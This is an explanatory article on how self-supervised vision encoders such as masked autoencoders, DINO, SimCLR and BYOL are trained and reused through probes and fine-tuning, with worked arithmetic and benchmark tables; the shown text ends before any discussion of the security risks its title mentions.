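# Masked autoencoders and self-supervised vision encoders: how they are trained, why their features are reused, and what the reuse puts at risk

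## What is a self-supervised vision encoder, and what does it mean to reuse one?

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into vectors, which are lists of numbers that other software can use. Researchers call these vectors an embedding, or the image's features. A self-supervised encoder gets its training target from the images themselves, for instance from a part of the picture hidden during training, so nobody has to label what each picture shows.

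An encoder trained this way doesn't perform a practical task by itself. To use it for a particular task, known as a downstream task, a developer attaches a small component called a head to the encoder's output and trains the head for that task. The task might be distinguishing species of fungi, outlining roads in aerial photographs or estimating the distance to an obstacle. The encoder that heads are built on is also called a backbone.

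### One image through a Vision Transformer

Most encoders of this kind are now Vision Transformers (ViTs), which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They applied the Transformer, the network behind modern language models, to pieces of an image instead of words.

The network cuts an image of height H and width W into N = HW/P² square patches with sides of P pixels. With P = 16, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches, in a 14 by 14 grid. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which the network multiplies by a learned matrix, the same one for every patch, to get a vector of length D. In ViT-Large, a common size and the one used in the examples below, D is 1,024.

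Such a vector doesn't record where in the picture the patch was, so the network adds a position embedding, a learned vector that differs from place to place. It also puts a class token, an extra learned vector that starts out the same for every image, at the front of the sequence. So 197 vectors enter the main body of the network, which has 24 layers in ViT-Large.

Each layer applies attention, then a small two-layer network that processes each of the 197 vectors separately. For attention, the layer multiplies every vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update one vector, it takes the dot product of that vector's query with all 197 keys, converts the results into positive weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values. (ViT-Large does this 16 times in parallel in every layer.) The layer then multiplies the average by another matrix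 and adds the result to the old vector. Attention lets a patch with a dog's ear draw on a patch with its paw at the other edge of the picture, even in the first layer. Convolutional networks, an older design, apply small filters to neighbouring pixels and need many stacked layers to connect distant regions, as Bourceanu, De La Fuente and colleagues (2025) explain in *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision*.

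The encoder outputs 197 vectors. Of these, 196 are patch tokens, each describing its own location in the context of the rest of the image. The other is the class token, which has gathered information from the whole image and which Dosovitskiy and colleagues use as its summary. *Beyond [cls]* (2024) notes that two later self-supervised models, I-JEPA and CAPI, omit the class token and average the patch tokens instead. Classification usually needs only a summary vector. Dense tasks, such as segmentation and depth estimation, need an answer for every location, so the head uses the patch tokens.

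The photograph consisted of 150,528 colour values. The class token has only 1,024 numbers, but the patch tokens together have 200,704, more than the photograph. The patch tokens can therefore hold a lot of information about an image that the class token lacks.

This design has very little knowledge of images built in. The position embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional layout when training starts, so the network has to learn all spatial relations from examples, and it needs many of them. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained on 1.3 million images, ViT-Large did worse than the smaller ViT-Base, and the full benefit of a larger model appeared only with 303 million images.

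### Labels, captions or images alone

All the data in that comparison, including the 303 million images, had labels. In supervised training, every image comes with a category from a fixed list, and the network learns to predict it. The usual dataset is ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, which is also the standard test of image classification. A larger version has 14 million images, and the set of 303 million, called JFT, is Google's own. Labelling costs money, and the fixed list is also a limitation because the network isn't trained to distinguish things that share a label. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, point out that ImageNet has a single label for all traffic and street signs. They suspect this is partly why their encoder beat the best ImageNet model by 14.7 points on a test of German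 traffic signs.

Their encoder, OpenAI's CLIP, learned from captions. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that train together on batches of N images and their N captions. Training raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how far two vectors point the same way) between the embeddings of each true pair and lowers it for the N² − N false pairings. With N at 32,768, that is about a billion false pairings per step. The data were 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Captions are much easier to collect than labels because people have already written them, but the method needs enormous numbers of them. SigLIP 2, a family of encoders from Google DeepMind (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025, *SigLIP 2*), trained on more than 40 billion pairs, according to *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025). Names for learning from paired text vary, and Radford and colleagues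 list earlier papers that called it unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. Since the text comes from people, it seems best to keep this training separate from self-supervised training.

Self-supervised training needs only images. Masked autoencoders reconstruct hidden patches, while joint-embedding methods make the embeddings of related views agree or predict one another. Both can use collections without captions, such as microscope slides or satellite photographs. People still choose the training images, partly with later tests in mind. For DINOv3, a recent encoder from Meta, Siméoni and colleagues began with about 17 billion public Instagram images and automatically selected a balanced set of 1,689 million. They added images that resembled chosen seed datasets, and then public datasets, including ImageNet. One training batch in ten came from ImageNet alone. In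 a shorter trial run, an encoder trained on this mixture scored 85.9 on retrieving pictures of Paris landmarks, compared with 63.3 for one trained on the raw pool. Because ImageNet is in the training data, a good ImageNet score from such an encoder doesn't measure how well it handles unfamiliar pictures.

### Ways of reusing an encoder

The least demanding way to reuse an encoder requires no further training. A developer runs a set of labelled images through the encoder and stores the embeddings. For a new image, the system finds the k stored embeddings nearest to the image's own embedding and assigns the most common label among them. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) describes the usual protocol, which measures nearness by cosine similarity and sets k to 10 or 20.

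*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) defines a linear probe as logistic regression on the encoder's features. For each class, the probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding and adds a constant, using weights and a constant specific to that class. It predicts the class with the highest total. The encoder stays frozen, meaning its weights do not change. Unlike nearest-neighbour lookup, the probe can learn to ignore parts of the embedding that are irrelevant to the task.

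A larger head can be trained on the same frozen encoder. One popular type scores all the patch tokens, averages them using the scores as weights, and classifies the result. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares about a dozen such designs. For tokens of 1,024 numbers, the simplest design adds a learned vector of 1,024 parameters to the linear classifier, while a version with full key and value matrices adds about 2.1 million parameters.

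Fine-tuning updates the encoder's weights instead of keeping them frozen. The developer replaces any pretraining head with a new one and continues training all the weights on the downstream task. This produces a different encoder, specialised for that task.

Researchers also use these procedures to test encoder quality. Besides ImageNet, they regularly use two benchmarks, ADE20K and COCO. ADE20K tests semantic segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel. Its score, mean intersection over union, is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area covered by either, averaged over categories. COCO, a crowd-labelled set with about 100,000 training photographs, tests object detection, which involves drawing a box around each object and naming it.

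### What the tests reveal and hide

The choice of test matters. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) evaluated one ViT-Large encoder on ImageNet several times, training more of the network each time. The parameter counts below are calculated from ViT-Large's dimensions and include a linear head for 1,000 classes.

| What the test trains | Parameters trained (approx.) | ImageNet accuracy |
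| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear head only | 1 million | 73.5% |
| Head and half of the last layer | 9 million | 79.1% |
| Head and the whole last layer | 14 million | 81.0% |
| Everything | 300 million | 84.9% |

Much of what this encoder had learned was evidently in a form that a linear head could not use. Across the many variants in the same paper, linear-probe and fine-tuning results were "largely uncorrelated". Another encoder, MoCo v3, did better on the linear probe but worse when one or more layers were fine-tuned.

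Fine-tuned accuracy is also an imperfect measure of what pretraining learned. The same network without pretraining, trained on ImageNet's labels with a careful recipe, reached 82.5%, so pretraining accounts for only 2.4 points of the 84.9%. Radford and colleagues preferred linear classifiers because fine-tuning adapts the features to each dataset and can hide what pretraining failed to learn.

*Masked Swingers* (Fuller, Lowe and colleagues, 2026) provides a more extreme case. It modified the masked autoencoder so that two views of an image exchange class tokens during training. In one variant, the views differed only in which patches were hidden. That variant scored 11.7% on ImageNet by nearest-neighbour lookup on the class token and 24.1% on the averaged patch tokens, but 82.0% after fine-tuning, the best result in that set of runs. Someone choosing an encoder by its lookup score would have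 rejected this one, while the fine-tuned score might have led them to deploy it frozen and get very poor results. Two tests that both keep the encoder frozen can also disagree. Another variant beat the ordinary masked autoencoder by 4.2 points on nearest-neighbour lookup but lost to it by 1.1 points on a linear probe.

A frozen encoder may also score low because the probe reads only a summary vector. *Attention, Please!* argues that linear probes understate encoders whose training works on local patches, because the useful information is spread across the patch tokens. Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) isolate the effect in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*. They use a frozen SigLIP encoder, which is trained on captions, but the point is general. Each image contains one small target, such as a red triangle, among 10 to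 50 distractors, some of the same colour and some of the same shape. The probe must classify the target's colour and shape correctly in both the original image and an edited copy where these have changed. Guessing succeeds on 2.8% of such pairs. Probes on a summary vector scored at most 3.5%, although they were near perfect when the target appeared alone. A head that used one learned vector to weight the patch tokens scored 93.5%.

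Averaging explains most of this. If an edit changes M of N patch tokens, the average over all tokens moves by only M/N of their average change. For an object that covers two of 196 patches, that is about 1%, and variation among the other objects easily exceeds it.

The weighted head was much less successful on natural photographs. When the task was to identify the colours of two objects of the same kind in one image, it got both right 17% of the time, compared with about 4% for the summary vectors. Even a head given the object's true location reached only 33%, so the readout is only part of the problem in real scenes.

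Larger heads also make results harder to interpret, because the more a head can learn by itself, the less its success shows about the encoder. There is no single score for which encoder is best, so the sensible test is one that resembles the intended use. A fine-tuning result should not count as evidence that the features work when the encoder is frozen.

### The arithmetic of reuse

A linear head that sorts images into 10 classes from a 1,024-number embedding has 1,024 × 10 weights and 10 constants, or 10,250 parameters in all. Dosovitskiy and colleagues report 307 million parameters for ViT-Large, about 30,000 times as many. Almost all of these are in the model's 24 layers, which have about 12.6 million each.

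The gap in computation is even wider. Each encoder layer applies its weights to all 197 vectors, so encoding one image takes roughly 60 billion multiplications, compared with 10,240 for the head.

Suppose ten teams each have such a task. If every team fine-tunes, they end up with ten encoders and about 3 billion parameters, and an image that needs all ten answers must go through all ten networks. If they share one frozen encoder, the ten heads add 102,500 parameters to the original 307 million, and one pass through the encoder feeds every head. Siméoni and colleagues stress this saving particularly for small devices. A team can also store the embeddings and later train a head for an eleventh task without running the encoder again. Heads for detection and segmentation are often much bigger than a linear layer, so they are not always this small relative to the encoder. NVIDIA's *Foundation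 Models* documentation, for example, pairs its backbones with a linear head for classification but with whole architectures for detection and segmentation.

This saving is possible because one set of features, learned without any labels for fungi, roads or distances, works for all of these tasks, and we still need to explain why it does. We also need to explain how sharing an encoder affects security, since ten systems with the same frozen encoder contain the same 307 million numbers and any weaknesses those numbers have.

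## How does a masked autoencoder learn from images without labels?

A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by predicting the colours of hidden image patches. The training program hides most of an image's patches, the network predicts their colours from the remaining patches, and the original image provides the correct colours. Kaiming He, Xinlei Chen and colleagues at Facebook AI Research introduced the method in 2021 in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*.

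### Why masking came late to vision

An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an input into an internal representation, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from that representation. The network would learn little by copying its input, so its designers make copying harder by restricting the representation to a few numbers or damaging the input. In a denoising autoencoder, the encoder receives a damaged input, such as one with parts hidden, and the decoder has to produce the clean original.

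BERT, a language model from Google, showed how well this works for text. It hides about 15% of the words in a passage and predicts them from the rest. Researchers had tried similar methods with images before BERT, but progress in vision was slower, and He and colleagues offer three reasons.

One is that convolutional networks, the architecture that dominated vision until about 2020, work on a complete grid of pixels and have no convenient place for a marker that means "missing". A Vision Transformer processes a list of vectors, one per patch, so it can leave out masked patches.

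The redundancy of images shaped the method most. Neighbouring patches largely repeat one another, so a network can fill in a missing patch of blue sky by continuing the colours around it, without having learned anything about skies. In a sentence, most words add information, and predicting even a few missing ones seems to require some understanding of the text. Masked autoencoders therefore hide far more of an image than BERT hides of a text, so that extending nearby lines and colours is no longer enough.

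The remaining reason is that the decoder plays a different role for images than for text. BERT's decoder can be very simple, and the words it outputs already carry meaning. An image decoder outputs pixels, which are much further from what a recognition task needs. How much of the pixel reconstruction the decoder can do by itself therefore affects how abstract the encoder's features become.

Earlier masked-image methods dealt with these problems in other ways. BEiT, the closest predecessor, hides patches and predicts their entry numbers in a fixed visual vocabulary instead of their pixels. A separate network, already trained on 250 million images, assigns image regions to these entries. This gives BEiT targets that resemble words, but it requires an additional network and additional data, which MAE doesn't need.

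### One training step

For the same 224 by 224 pixel photograph and ViT-Large encoder, the usual first steps give 196 patch vectors with position embeddings, except that MAE calculates the position embeddings from sine and cosine functions instead of learning them.

Next, the program shuffles the 196 vectors and deletes the last 75% of the list. This leaves 49 visible patches and hides 147. The program makes a new random selection on every pass through the data, so an image rarely has the same set of patches hidden twice.

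The encoder processes only the 49 visible vectors and a class token. Its input contains no placeholders for the hidden patches, but the position embeddings encode where each visible patch was in the image.

A linear layer then shrinks each output vector to 512 numbers, the width of the decoder. The program appends 147 copies of a mask token, a learned vector that marks a patch to be predicted, and reverses the shuffle to restore the original patch order. It also adds position embeddings for the decoder. Without them, all the mask tokens would be identical and the decoder would make the same prediction for each.

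The decoder is a smaller Transformer with eight layers. Its attention lets the mask tokens receive information from the encoded visible patches and from one another. A final linear layer converts each resulting vector into 768 numbers, the predicted colour values of one patch. The 147 hidden patches of one photograph therefore have 147 × 768 = 112,896 predicted values.

The loss compares these predictions with the original. Fuller and colleagues write it as

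L = (1/|M|) Σ_{i ∈ M} ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

where M is the set of hidden patches, xᵢ holds the 768 true values of patch i, and x̂ᵢ holds the 768 predicted ones. The term between the sum sign and the end of the line adds up the squared errors in one patch. Dividing by 768 as well gives the mean squared error per colour value and only changes the scale.

The loss is computed only on the masked patches. When He and colleagues computed it over all patches, accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. MAE's reconstructions look blurred because the loss is a squared error. If there are several plausible ways to fill a masked patch, the prediction with the lowest expected error is their average.

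Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together. The encoder has no target of its own and improves only by producing output that helps the decoder reconstruct images. This also protects MAE from collapse, in which an encoder gives every image nearly the same embedding, because a decoder that received the same vectors for every image couldn't reconstruct different images. As Fuller and colleagues point out, MAE therefore doesn't need to compare images in a batch, which keeps its memory requirements low.

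After training, the developer discards the decoder and gives the encoder complete images with all 196 patches.

### What leaving patches out saves

Attention compares every vector with every other one, so encoding 49 patches instead of 196 cuts the number of pairs in each encoder layer from 38,416 to 2,401, or one sixteenth. The encoder's total work falls only to about a quarter, because at this image size the pairwise comparisons are about 3% of ViT-Large's work and the rest grows in proportion to the number of vectors.

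Going by the network's dimensions, the encoder needs about 15 billion multiplications per image, instead of the 61 billion it would need if it also processed the mask tokens. The decoder processes all 196 positions and adds about 5 billion in either case, so the total falls from about 66 billion to about 20 billion. This agrees with the 3.3-fold saving that He and colleagues report.

Training ViT-Large for 800 epochs (passes through ImageNet) took 15.4 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, compared with 42.4 hours when the encoder also processed mask tokens. For the larger ViT-Huge, the times were 34.5 hours and an estimated 120 hours. The longest ViT-Large run, 1,600 epochs, took 31 hours. MoCo v3, a joint-embedding method, took 36 hours for 300 epochs on the same hardware because its encoder processes two full views of each image.

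### The design experiments of 2021

Kaiming He and colleagues changed one design choice at a time, using ViT-Large and ImageNet throughout. Their default setup hides 75% of patches at random, uses an eight-layer decoder, predicts raw pixel values and trains for 800 epochs.

| Change from the default | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.5% | 84.9% |
| Mask tokens also enter the encoder | 59.6% | 84.2% |
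| One decoder layer instead of eight | 65.5% | 84.8% |
| Hide large blocks, 50% of the image | 72.3% | 83.9% |
| Hide large blocks, 75% of the image | 63.9% | 82.8% |
| Keep one patch in four on a regular grid | 66.0% | 84.0% |
| Predict pixels normalised within each patch | 73.9% | 85.4% |
| Predict vocabulary entries, as BEiT does | 71.6% | 85.3% |
| No cropping or flipping of training images | 65.7% | 84.0% |

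The baseline for the right-hand column is 82.5%, which the same network reached without pretraining. Pretraining with 75% of the image hidden in large blocks gave almost no improvement over that baseline.

The masking ratio had the largest effect on the probe. Accuracy rose from 54.6% at the lowest ratio tested to 73.5% when 75% of the image was masked, which fits the argument about redundancy. Earlier masked-image methods had hidden only 20% to 50% of the image. Fine-tuned accuracy was much less sensitive to the ratio, and ratios between 40% and 80% all worked well.

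Putting mask tokens in the encoder lowered the probe result the most. Mask tokens then make up three quarters of the encoder's input during pretraining, but the complete images it receives later contain none. The encoder can adjust to this difference during fine-tuning, but not when it is frozen. SimMIM, another masked-image method, keeps the mask tokens in the encoder. *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* (2026) describes SimMIM as using a single linear layer as the decoder and absolute instead of squared errors in the loss.

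Decoder depth also matters because the last layers of an autoencoder have to specialise in producing pixels, and if the decoder is shallow, some of that specialisation ends up in the encoder. The probe scored eight points higher with eight decoder layers than with one. After fine-tuning, the difference was 0.1 points, because fine-tuning can repurpose the encoder's last layers.

The experiments with mask shapes show that better reconstruction doesn't mean better features, so a developer can't choose between designs by looking at the reconstructions. Keeping one patch in four on a regular grid made the task easier, with a lower loss and sharper pictures, but both accuracies fell. Masking large blocks made the task harder and the pictures blurrier, and accuracy also fell. Fuller and colleagues found something similar in 2026. When they gave the decoder every encoded token from a second view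 of the image, reconstruction loss dropped by 9%, but nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet was 18 points lower than when the decoder received only one summary vector from that view.

The best pixel target is computed by subtracting each patch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes overall brightness and contrast, so faint texture counts for more in the loss. This target did about as well as BEiT's vocabulary after fine-tuning and better on the probe. Keeping only the 96 largest components of each patch, which discards fine detail, made both results worse. This suggests that the detail helps training, even though a classifier may never need it.

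MAE needs less data augmentation (random changes to the training images) than joint-embedding methods do. Random cropping was enough, and random colour changes made its results worse. He and colleagues cite earlier results in which two joint-embedding methods, BYOL and SimCLR, lost 13 and 28 points when cropping was the only augmentation. In MAE, the changing masks already provide most of the variety.

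All these comparisons use one encoder size and one dataset, and some of the conclusions changed when later researchers trained larger encoders on more images. With normalised pixels and 1,600 epochs of pretraining, the recipe reached a fine-tuned accuracy of 85.9% with ViT-Large and 86.9% with ViT-Huge, compared with 82.6% and 83.1% for the same models trained from scratch. ViT-Huge at a higher resolution reached 87.8%, then the best result for a method that used only ImageNet's 1.3 million images. The gain from pretraining grew with model size, from 1.3 points for ViT-Base to 3.3 for ViT-Large and 3.8 for ViT-Huge.

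### Where the useful information sits

The default encoder scores 11.4 points lower on the probe than after fine-tuning, and retraining just the last of its 24 layers recovers 7.5 of those points. The first 23 layers must therefore already provide much of the information needed for classification.

Part of the trouble is that the encoder's best features come before its last layer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, tested features from several depths of the published MAE encoders. In ViT-Huge, nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet was 55.0% at the last of 32 layers and 62.1% at layer 24. A linear head for segmentation on ADE20K scored 35.1 at the last layer and 38.4 at layer 20. In ViT-Large, nearest-neighbour accuracy was highest three layers before the end. Yang and colleagues suspect that MAE's decoder is too weak, so the encoder's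 last layers do some of the decoding.

Choosing a better layer gains three to seven points in these tests, so it probably doesn't account for the whole gap. Some of the information is also encoded non-linearly, and fine-tuning adds knowledge from the labels. For a published MAE encoder used frozen, the features from a few layers before the end are worth trying.

### From images to video

Video is even more redundant than photographs, since successive frames are often nearly identical. If redundancy is why heavy masking works, video should need even more masking. *Masked Autoencoders As Spatiotemporal Learners* (2022) found that it does, with the best results coming from hiding 90% of patches at random in space and time. Pretraining raised ViT-Large's accuracy on Kinetics-400, a test of recognising human actions, by 13 points over training from scratch, a far bigger gain than on ImageNet.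 Because the encoder processes only a tenth of the patches, the method in theory needs 7.7 times less computation than encoding all of them.

Random masking works less well on video when little moves. A typical clip has 16 frames, and each patch covers two of them, so every location appears at eight time steps. With 90% of patches hidden at random, the chance that a location stays hidden at all eight is 0.9⁸, or 43%. At the other 57% of locations, the network can copy what is hidden from another time step if the scene is still. *VideoMAE* (2022) therefore hides the same locations in every frame, which is known as tube masking, and takes frames at wider intervals so that they differ more.

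The effect of the mask's pattern is less clear. In *Image Classifiers are Efficient Self-Supervised Video Representation Learners* (2026), tube masks beat random masks by about 1%. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) trained a ViT-Large to reconstruct video pixels with several kinds of mask and got the best accuracy from masks made of several large blocks, not from VideoMAE's pattern. High masking ratios have remained effective across this work, but the best mask shape seems to depend on the set-up.

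Other methods give the decoder a second picture, and *DIME* (2026) describes two of them. SiamMAE hides patches of a later video frame and reconstructs them with the help of an earlier, complete frame, so the network has to learn how things moved between the two. CroCo does the same with two photographs of one scene from different viewpoints.

### Changed masks and decoders

Much of the later work on still images has gone into choosing what to hide. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder*, found that an MAE begins to group patches by texture and colour very early in training, and they use this grouping to make better masks. Once the grouping is good enough, which took about 50 epochs in their analysis, their method splits each image's patches into two groups and concentrates the masking on the group that covers the main object. Earlier methods of this sort relied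 on a separate pretrained network to find the object. Shin and colleagues report that their masks speed up learning.

Yang and colleagues kept the masks random but hid larger regions. When single patches are hidden at a ratio of 75%, roughly 70% of them still have a visible patch directly beside them (ignoring the image's edges), so the model has plenty to copy from. Hiding two-by-two squares of patches instead raised nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet by 19 points and ADE20K segmentation by 6. Eight-by-eight squares gave poor results because too much became unpredictable.

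This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2021 result that random single patches work best, because the blocks in that experiment were generally large and included no small ones. Yang and colleagues also used a bigger encoder, ViT-Huge, and ten times as many images.

The same goes for the decoder. In 2021, going from 8 to 12 layers did not improve results further. In the newer experiments, going from 8 to 32 layers raised nearest-neighbour accuracy from 35.3% to 55.8%, which supports the suspicion that the original decoder was too weak. But a wider and deeper decoder, with 48 layers, lowered accuracy to 32.0%, presumably because it could do the work that the encoder should have learned to do.

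Other changes to the decoder made less difference. In CrossMAE, which *VINO* (2026) summarises, the mask tokens use information only from the visible patches, not from one another, and the features are no worse. Yang and colleagues also tried this and found it slightly faster but no more accurate. Predicting only some of the hidden patches made the features worse. Adding the visible patches to the loss also made them worse, substantially in their experiments but by half a point in 2021.

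### Pixel-based encoders since late 2025

Yang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, combined the larger masks and the deeper decoder in an encoder called Pixio. They also gave it eight class tokens instead of one, arguing that a single vector can't summarise the objects, layout, style and camera position of a scene. In a separate experiment, using four class tokens instead of one raised nearest-neighbour accuracy from 63.3% to 75.1%.

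The largest Pixio encoder has 5.4 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion web images at 256 by 256 pixels. Each image divides into 16 squares of four by four patches, and training hides 12 of these squares. An earlier Pixio model computed a reconstruction loss for each image, and the program drew images with a high loss more often, which reduced the share of easy pictures such as product photographs on a plain background. Another filter removed many images that were mostly text.

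The extra data helped little without the new design. An original-style MAE trained on the same 2 billion images scored 37.9% on nearest-neighbour lookup, compared with 59.5% for a version with the three changes.

For the main comparisons, Yang and colleagues used a smaller encoder with 631 million parameters. The table shows its results when frozen, next to those of the original MAE and of DINOv3, a joint-embedding encoder. The depth figures are errors, so lower is better, and the segmentation figures are mean intersection over union.

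| Test | Original MAE (631 million) | DINOv3 (841 million) | Pixio (631 million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indoor depth, linear head | 0.595 | 0.559 | 0.366 |
| Indoor depth, large head | 0.465 | 0.320 | 0.268 |
| Driving depth, linear head | 4.419 | 4.944 | 3.494 |
| ADE20K segmentation, linear head | 35.2 | 50.3 | 50.2 |
| ADE20K segmentation, large head | 37.6 | 52.3 | 53.6 |

Pixio was clearly better on depth and about equal on segmentation. It also led on robot-control tasks, averaging 78.4 against 75.3. It trailed DINOv3 on an ImageNet linear probe, though the gap shrank when the last layer was trainable. When the whole network was trained on synthetic depth data and tested on real driving scenes, Pixio did slightly worse than both DINOv3 and its predecessor, DINOv2. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the street photographs in DINOv2's training data.

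ImageNet results depend heavily on the training images as well. A Pixio model trained only on ImageNet reached 77.2% on nearest-neighbour lookup, compared with 59.5% for one trained on 2 billion web images, but it was worse at depth estimation and segmentation. Since DINOv3's training data also included ImageNet, its lead on the probe is hard to interpret.

The developers ran these tests themselves, and the systems they compared differ in data, size and training as well as in the loss. The smaller Pixio encoder learned from pixels only indirectly, by being trained to reproduce the embeddings of the 5.4-billion-parameter encoder, a procedure called distillation. The DINOv3 encoder in the table was also distilled from a larger one. Even so, the results are good evidence that an encoder whose training signal ultimately comes from pixels can compete with the best joint-embedding encoders on dense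 tasks. In 2021, such encoders were competitive only after fine-tuning.

Fuller and colleagues try to fix MAE's weak summary vector at a much smaller scale with Masked Swingers, a method that exchanges class tokens between two views of an image. In the main versions, the views differ in random changes as well as in their masks, so a class token helps to reconstruct the other view only if it describes what the two have in common. Across ten tests with frozen features, the version that exchanges tokens on half of the images beat the published MAE encoder by 10.7 points on average. Another 50 epochs of exchanging class tokens between an image and its nearest neighbour in the dataset raised ImageNet lookup from 56.1% to 61.3%, but recognition of handwritten characters fell by 7 points. Fuller and colleagues acknowledge that the method can still trail joint-embedding encoders such as SimDINOv2.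 It also needs data augmentation to create the views, so it loses one of MAE's advantages.

A fairer test of the losses keeps everything else as equal as possible. In *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources*, Englert and Dubbelman (2026) trained the same ViT-Base on the same collection of videos for 80,000 steps with each method, then froze it. DINOv2's training method reached 62.2% on ImageNet, compared with 48.3% for I-JEPA, which predicts the features of hidden regions, and 42.7% for MAE. DINOv2's method also did best on depth estimation, where Pixio had beaten DINOv2's successor.

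The short schedule probably hurts MAE most, because its original training ran for about 500,000 steps and accuracy was still rising at the end. Englert and Dubbelman also tested the 2021 design without Pixio's changes, and they matched the number of steps, not the amount of computation. Their study shows that the original MAE is a poor choice for short training runs, but it doesn't show which loss would work best with Pixio's design and a long run.

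In the same study, pixel reconstruction had one large advantage, in estimating how a camera had rotated between video frames. MAE on single images scored 86.2% and MAE on video 90.7%, compared with 45.2% for DINOv2. Video MAE was also the best at tracking points. When Englert and Dubbelman added MAE's loss to DINOv2's, ImageNet accuracy rose from 62.2% to 62.8%, and segmentation improved by 0.4 to 0.7 points on all three datasets. Those gains are small, but reconstructing pixels evidently helped even though DINOv2 already predicts the features of hidden patches.

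## How do encoders learn by matching views or predicting features?

Joint-embedding methods train an encoder by comparing embeddings, so the network never has to produce pixels. In the simplest version, the training program makes two altered copies of a photograph, called views, by cropping it at random and changing its colours. It then adjusts the encoder to make the embeddings of the two views more similar. A close crop of a dog's head and a paler crop of the whole dog share few pixel values, so the encoder can only give them similar embeddings by relying on something they have in common, such as the dog. It can leave out details that differ between the crops, such as those of the lawn.

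The changes a developer applies to an image determine what its views have in common. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours overall, so with cropping alone an encoder can match them by colour and learn little else. Random colour changes remove that shortcut, which is why SimCLR did much worse without them.

An encoder could match every pair perfectly by giving all images the same embedding. This failure is called collapse, and joint-embedding methods differ mainly in how they prevent it.

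### Contrastive learning

Contrastive methods also compare views of different images, known as negative pairs, and push their embeddings apart. In SimCLR, which a Google team published in 2020, a batch of N images gives 2N views. For view i, whose partner from the same photograph is view j, the loss is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here z is a view's embedding and sim is cosine similarity. The sum runs over every other view in the batch, including the partner. The fraction works like the probability of picking the right partner out of the batch, and the loss is close to zero when that probability is close to one. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the probability.

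A batch of two photographs, one of a dog and one of a car, gives two views of each, so each view is compared with three others. If one dog view has a similarity of 0.8 with the other dog view and of 0.2 and 0.1 with the two car views, and τ is 0.5, the three exponentials are 4.95, 1.49 and 1.22. The fraction is 4.95/7.67, or 0.65, and the loss is 0.44. If the encoder collapsed, all three similarities would be 1, the fraction would be one third and the loss would rise to 1.10, so collapse no longer minimizes the loss. With τ at 0.1, the original similarities give a fraction of 0.997 and almost no loss, so training would concentrate on pairs that are harder to tell apart.

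CLIP's training has the same form, with a caption in place of the second view. SimCLR also adds a small network on top of the encoder, computes the loss on that network's output, and discards the network after training. Most later methods kept this arrangement because the layers closest to the loss tend to lose information that other tasks need.

Negative pairs have two drawbacks. First, they work best in large numbers, which takes a lot of memory. SimCLR's standard batch had 4,096 photographs, giving each view 8,190 negatives. MoCo, from Facebook, reduced the memory needed by keeping a queue of embeddings from earlier batches. Second, because training uses no labels, the loss pushes apart photographs of two different dogs just as it does photographs of a dog and a car.

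### Preventing collapse without negative pairs

BYOL, which DeepMind published in 2020, uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student encodes one view, and a small extra network called the predictor uses the result to predict the teacher's embedding of the other view. The loss is 2 − 2cos(q, z), where q is the prediction and z is the teacher's embedding. Gradients update only the student. The program treats the teacher's output as a fixed target, a rule known as stop-gradient, and after each step moves the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's:

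θ_teacher ← m·θ_teacher + (1 − m)·θ_student

The teacher's weights are an exponential moving average of the student's. With m at 0.996, BYOL's starting value, this is roughly an average over the last few hundred steps.

This loss doesn't rule out collapse. It would be zero if both networks produced the same constant vector for every image, but in practice training doesn't reach that solution. SimSiam, a simplified version from Facebook, worked even when the teacher had exactly the student's current weights, but it collapsed when gradients could flow through both branches. So the slow teacher improves results but isn't strictly necessary, and avoiding collapse depends on how training happens to behave.

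DINO, from Facebook in 2021, keeps the slow teacher, but both networks output a probability distribution over tens of thousands of categories with no preset meaning, and the student learns to match the teacher's distribution. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones, so the student has to predict from a paw what the teacher outputs for most of a dog. To prevent collapse, the program subtracts a running average from the teacher's scores, which stops the teacher from favouring one category for every image. It also uses a low temperature to sharpen the teacher's distribution, which stops the probability from spreading evenly over all categories. Training a network on the outputs of a version of itself is called self-distillation.

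The same kind of target appeared earlier in SwAV, another Facebook method from 2020. SwAV compares each embedding with a set of learned reference vectors called prototypes, and predicts the assignment of one view from the other. It prevents collapse by using the Sinkhorn-Knopp procedure to make each batch use all prototypes about equally. Suppose the first of two images scores 8 for prototype A and 2 for prototype B, and the second scores 6 and 4, so both match A better. The procedure rescales the scores so that each prototype's total is one, then does the same for each image. The first image now has 63% of its weight on A, and the second has 61% on B. The second image has moved to B because the first is a better fit for A. Repeating both steps a few times brings the totals into balance.

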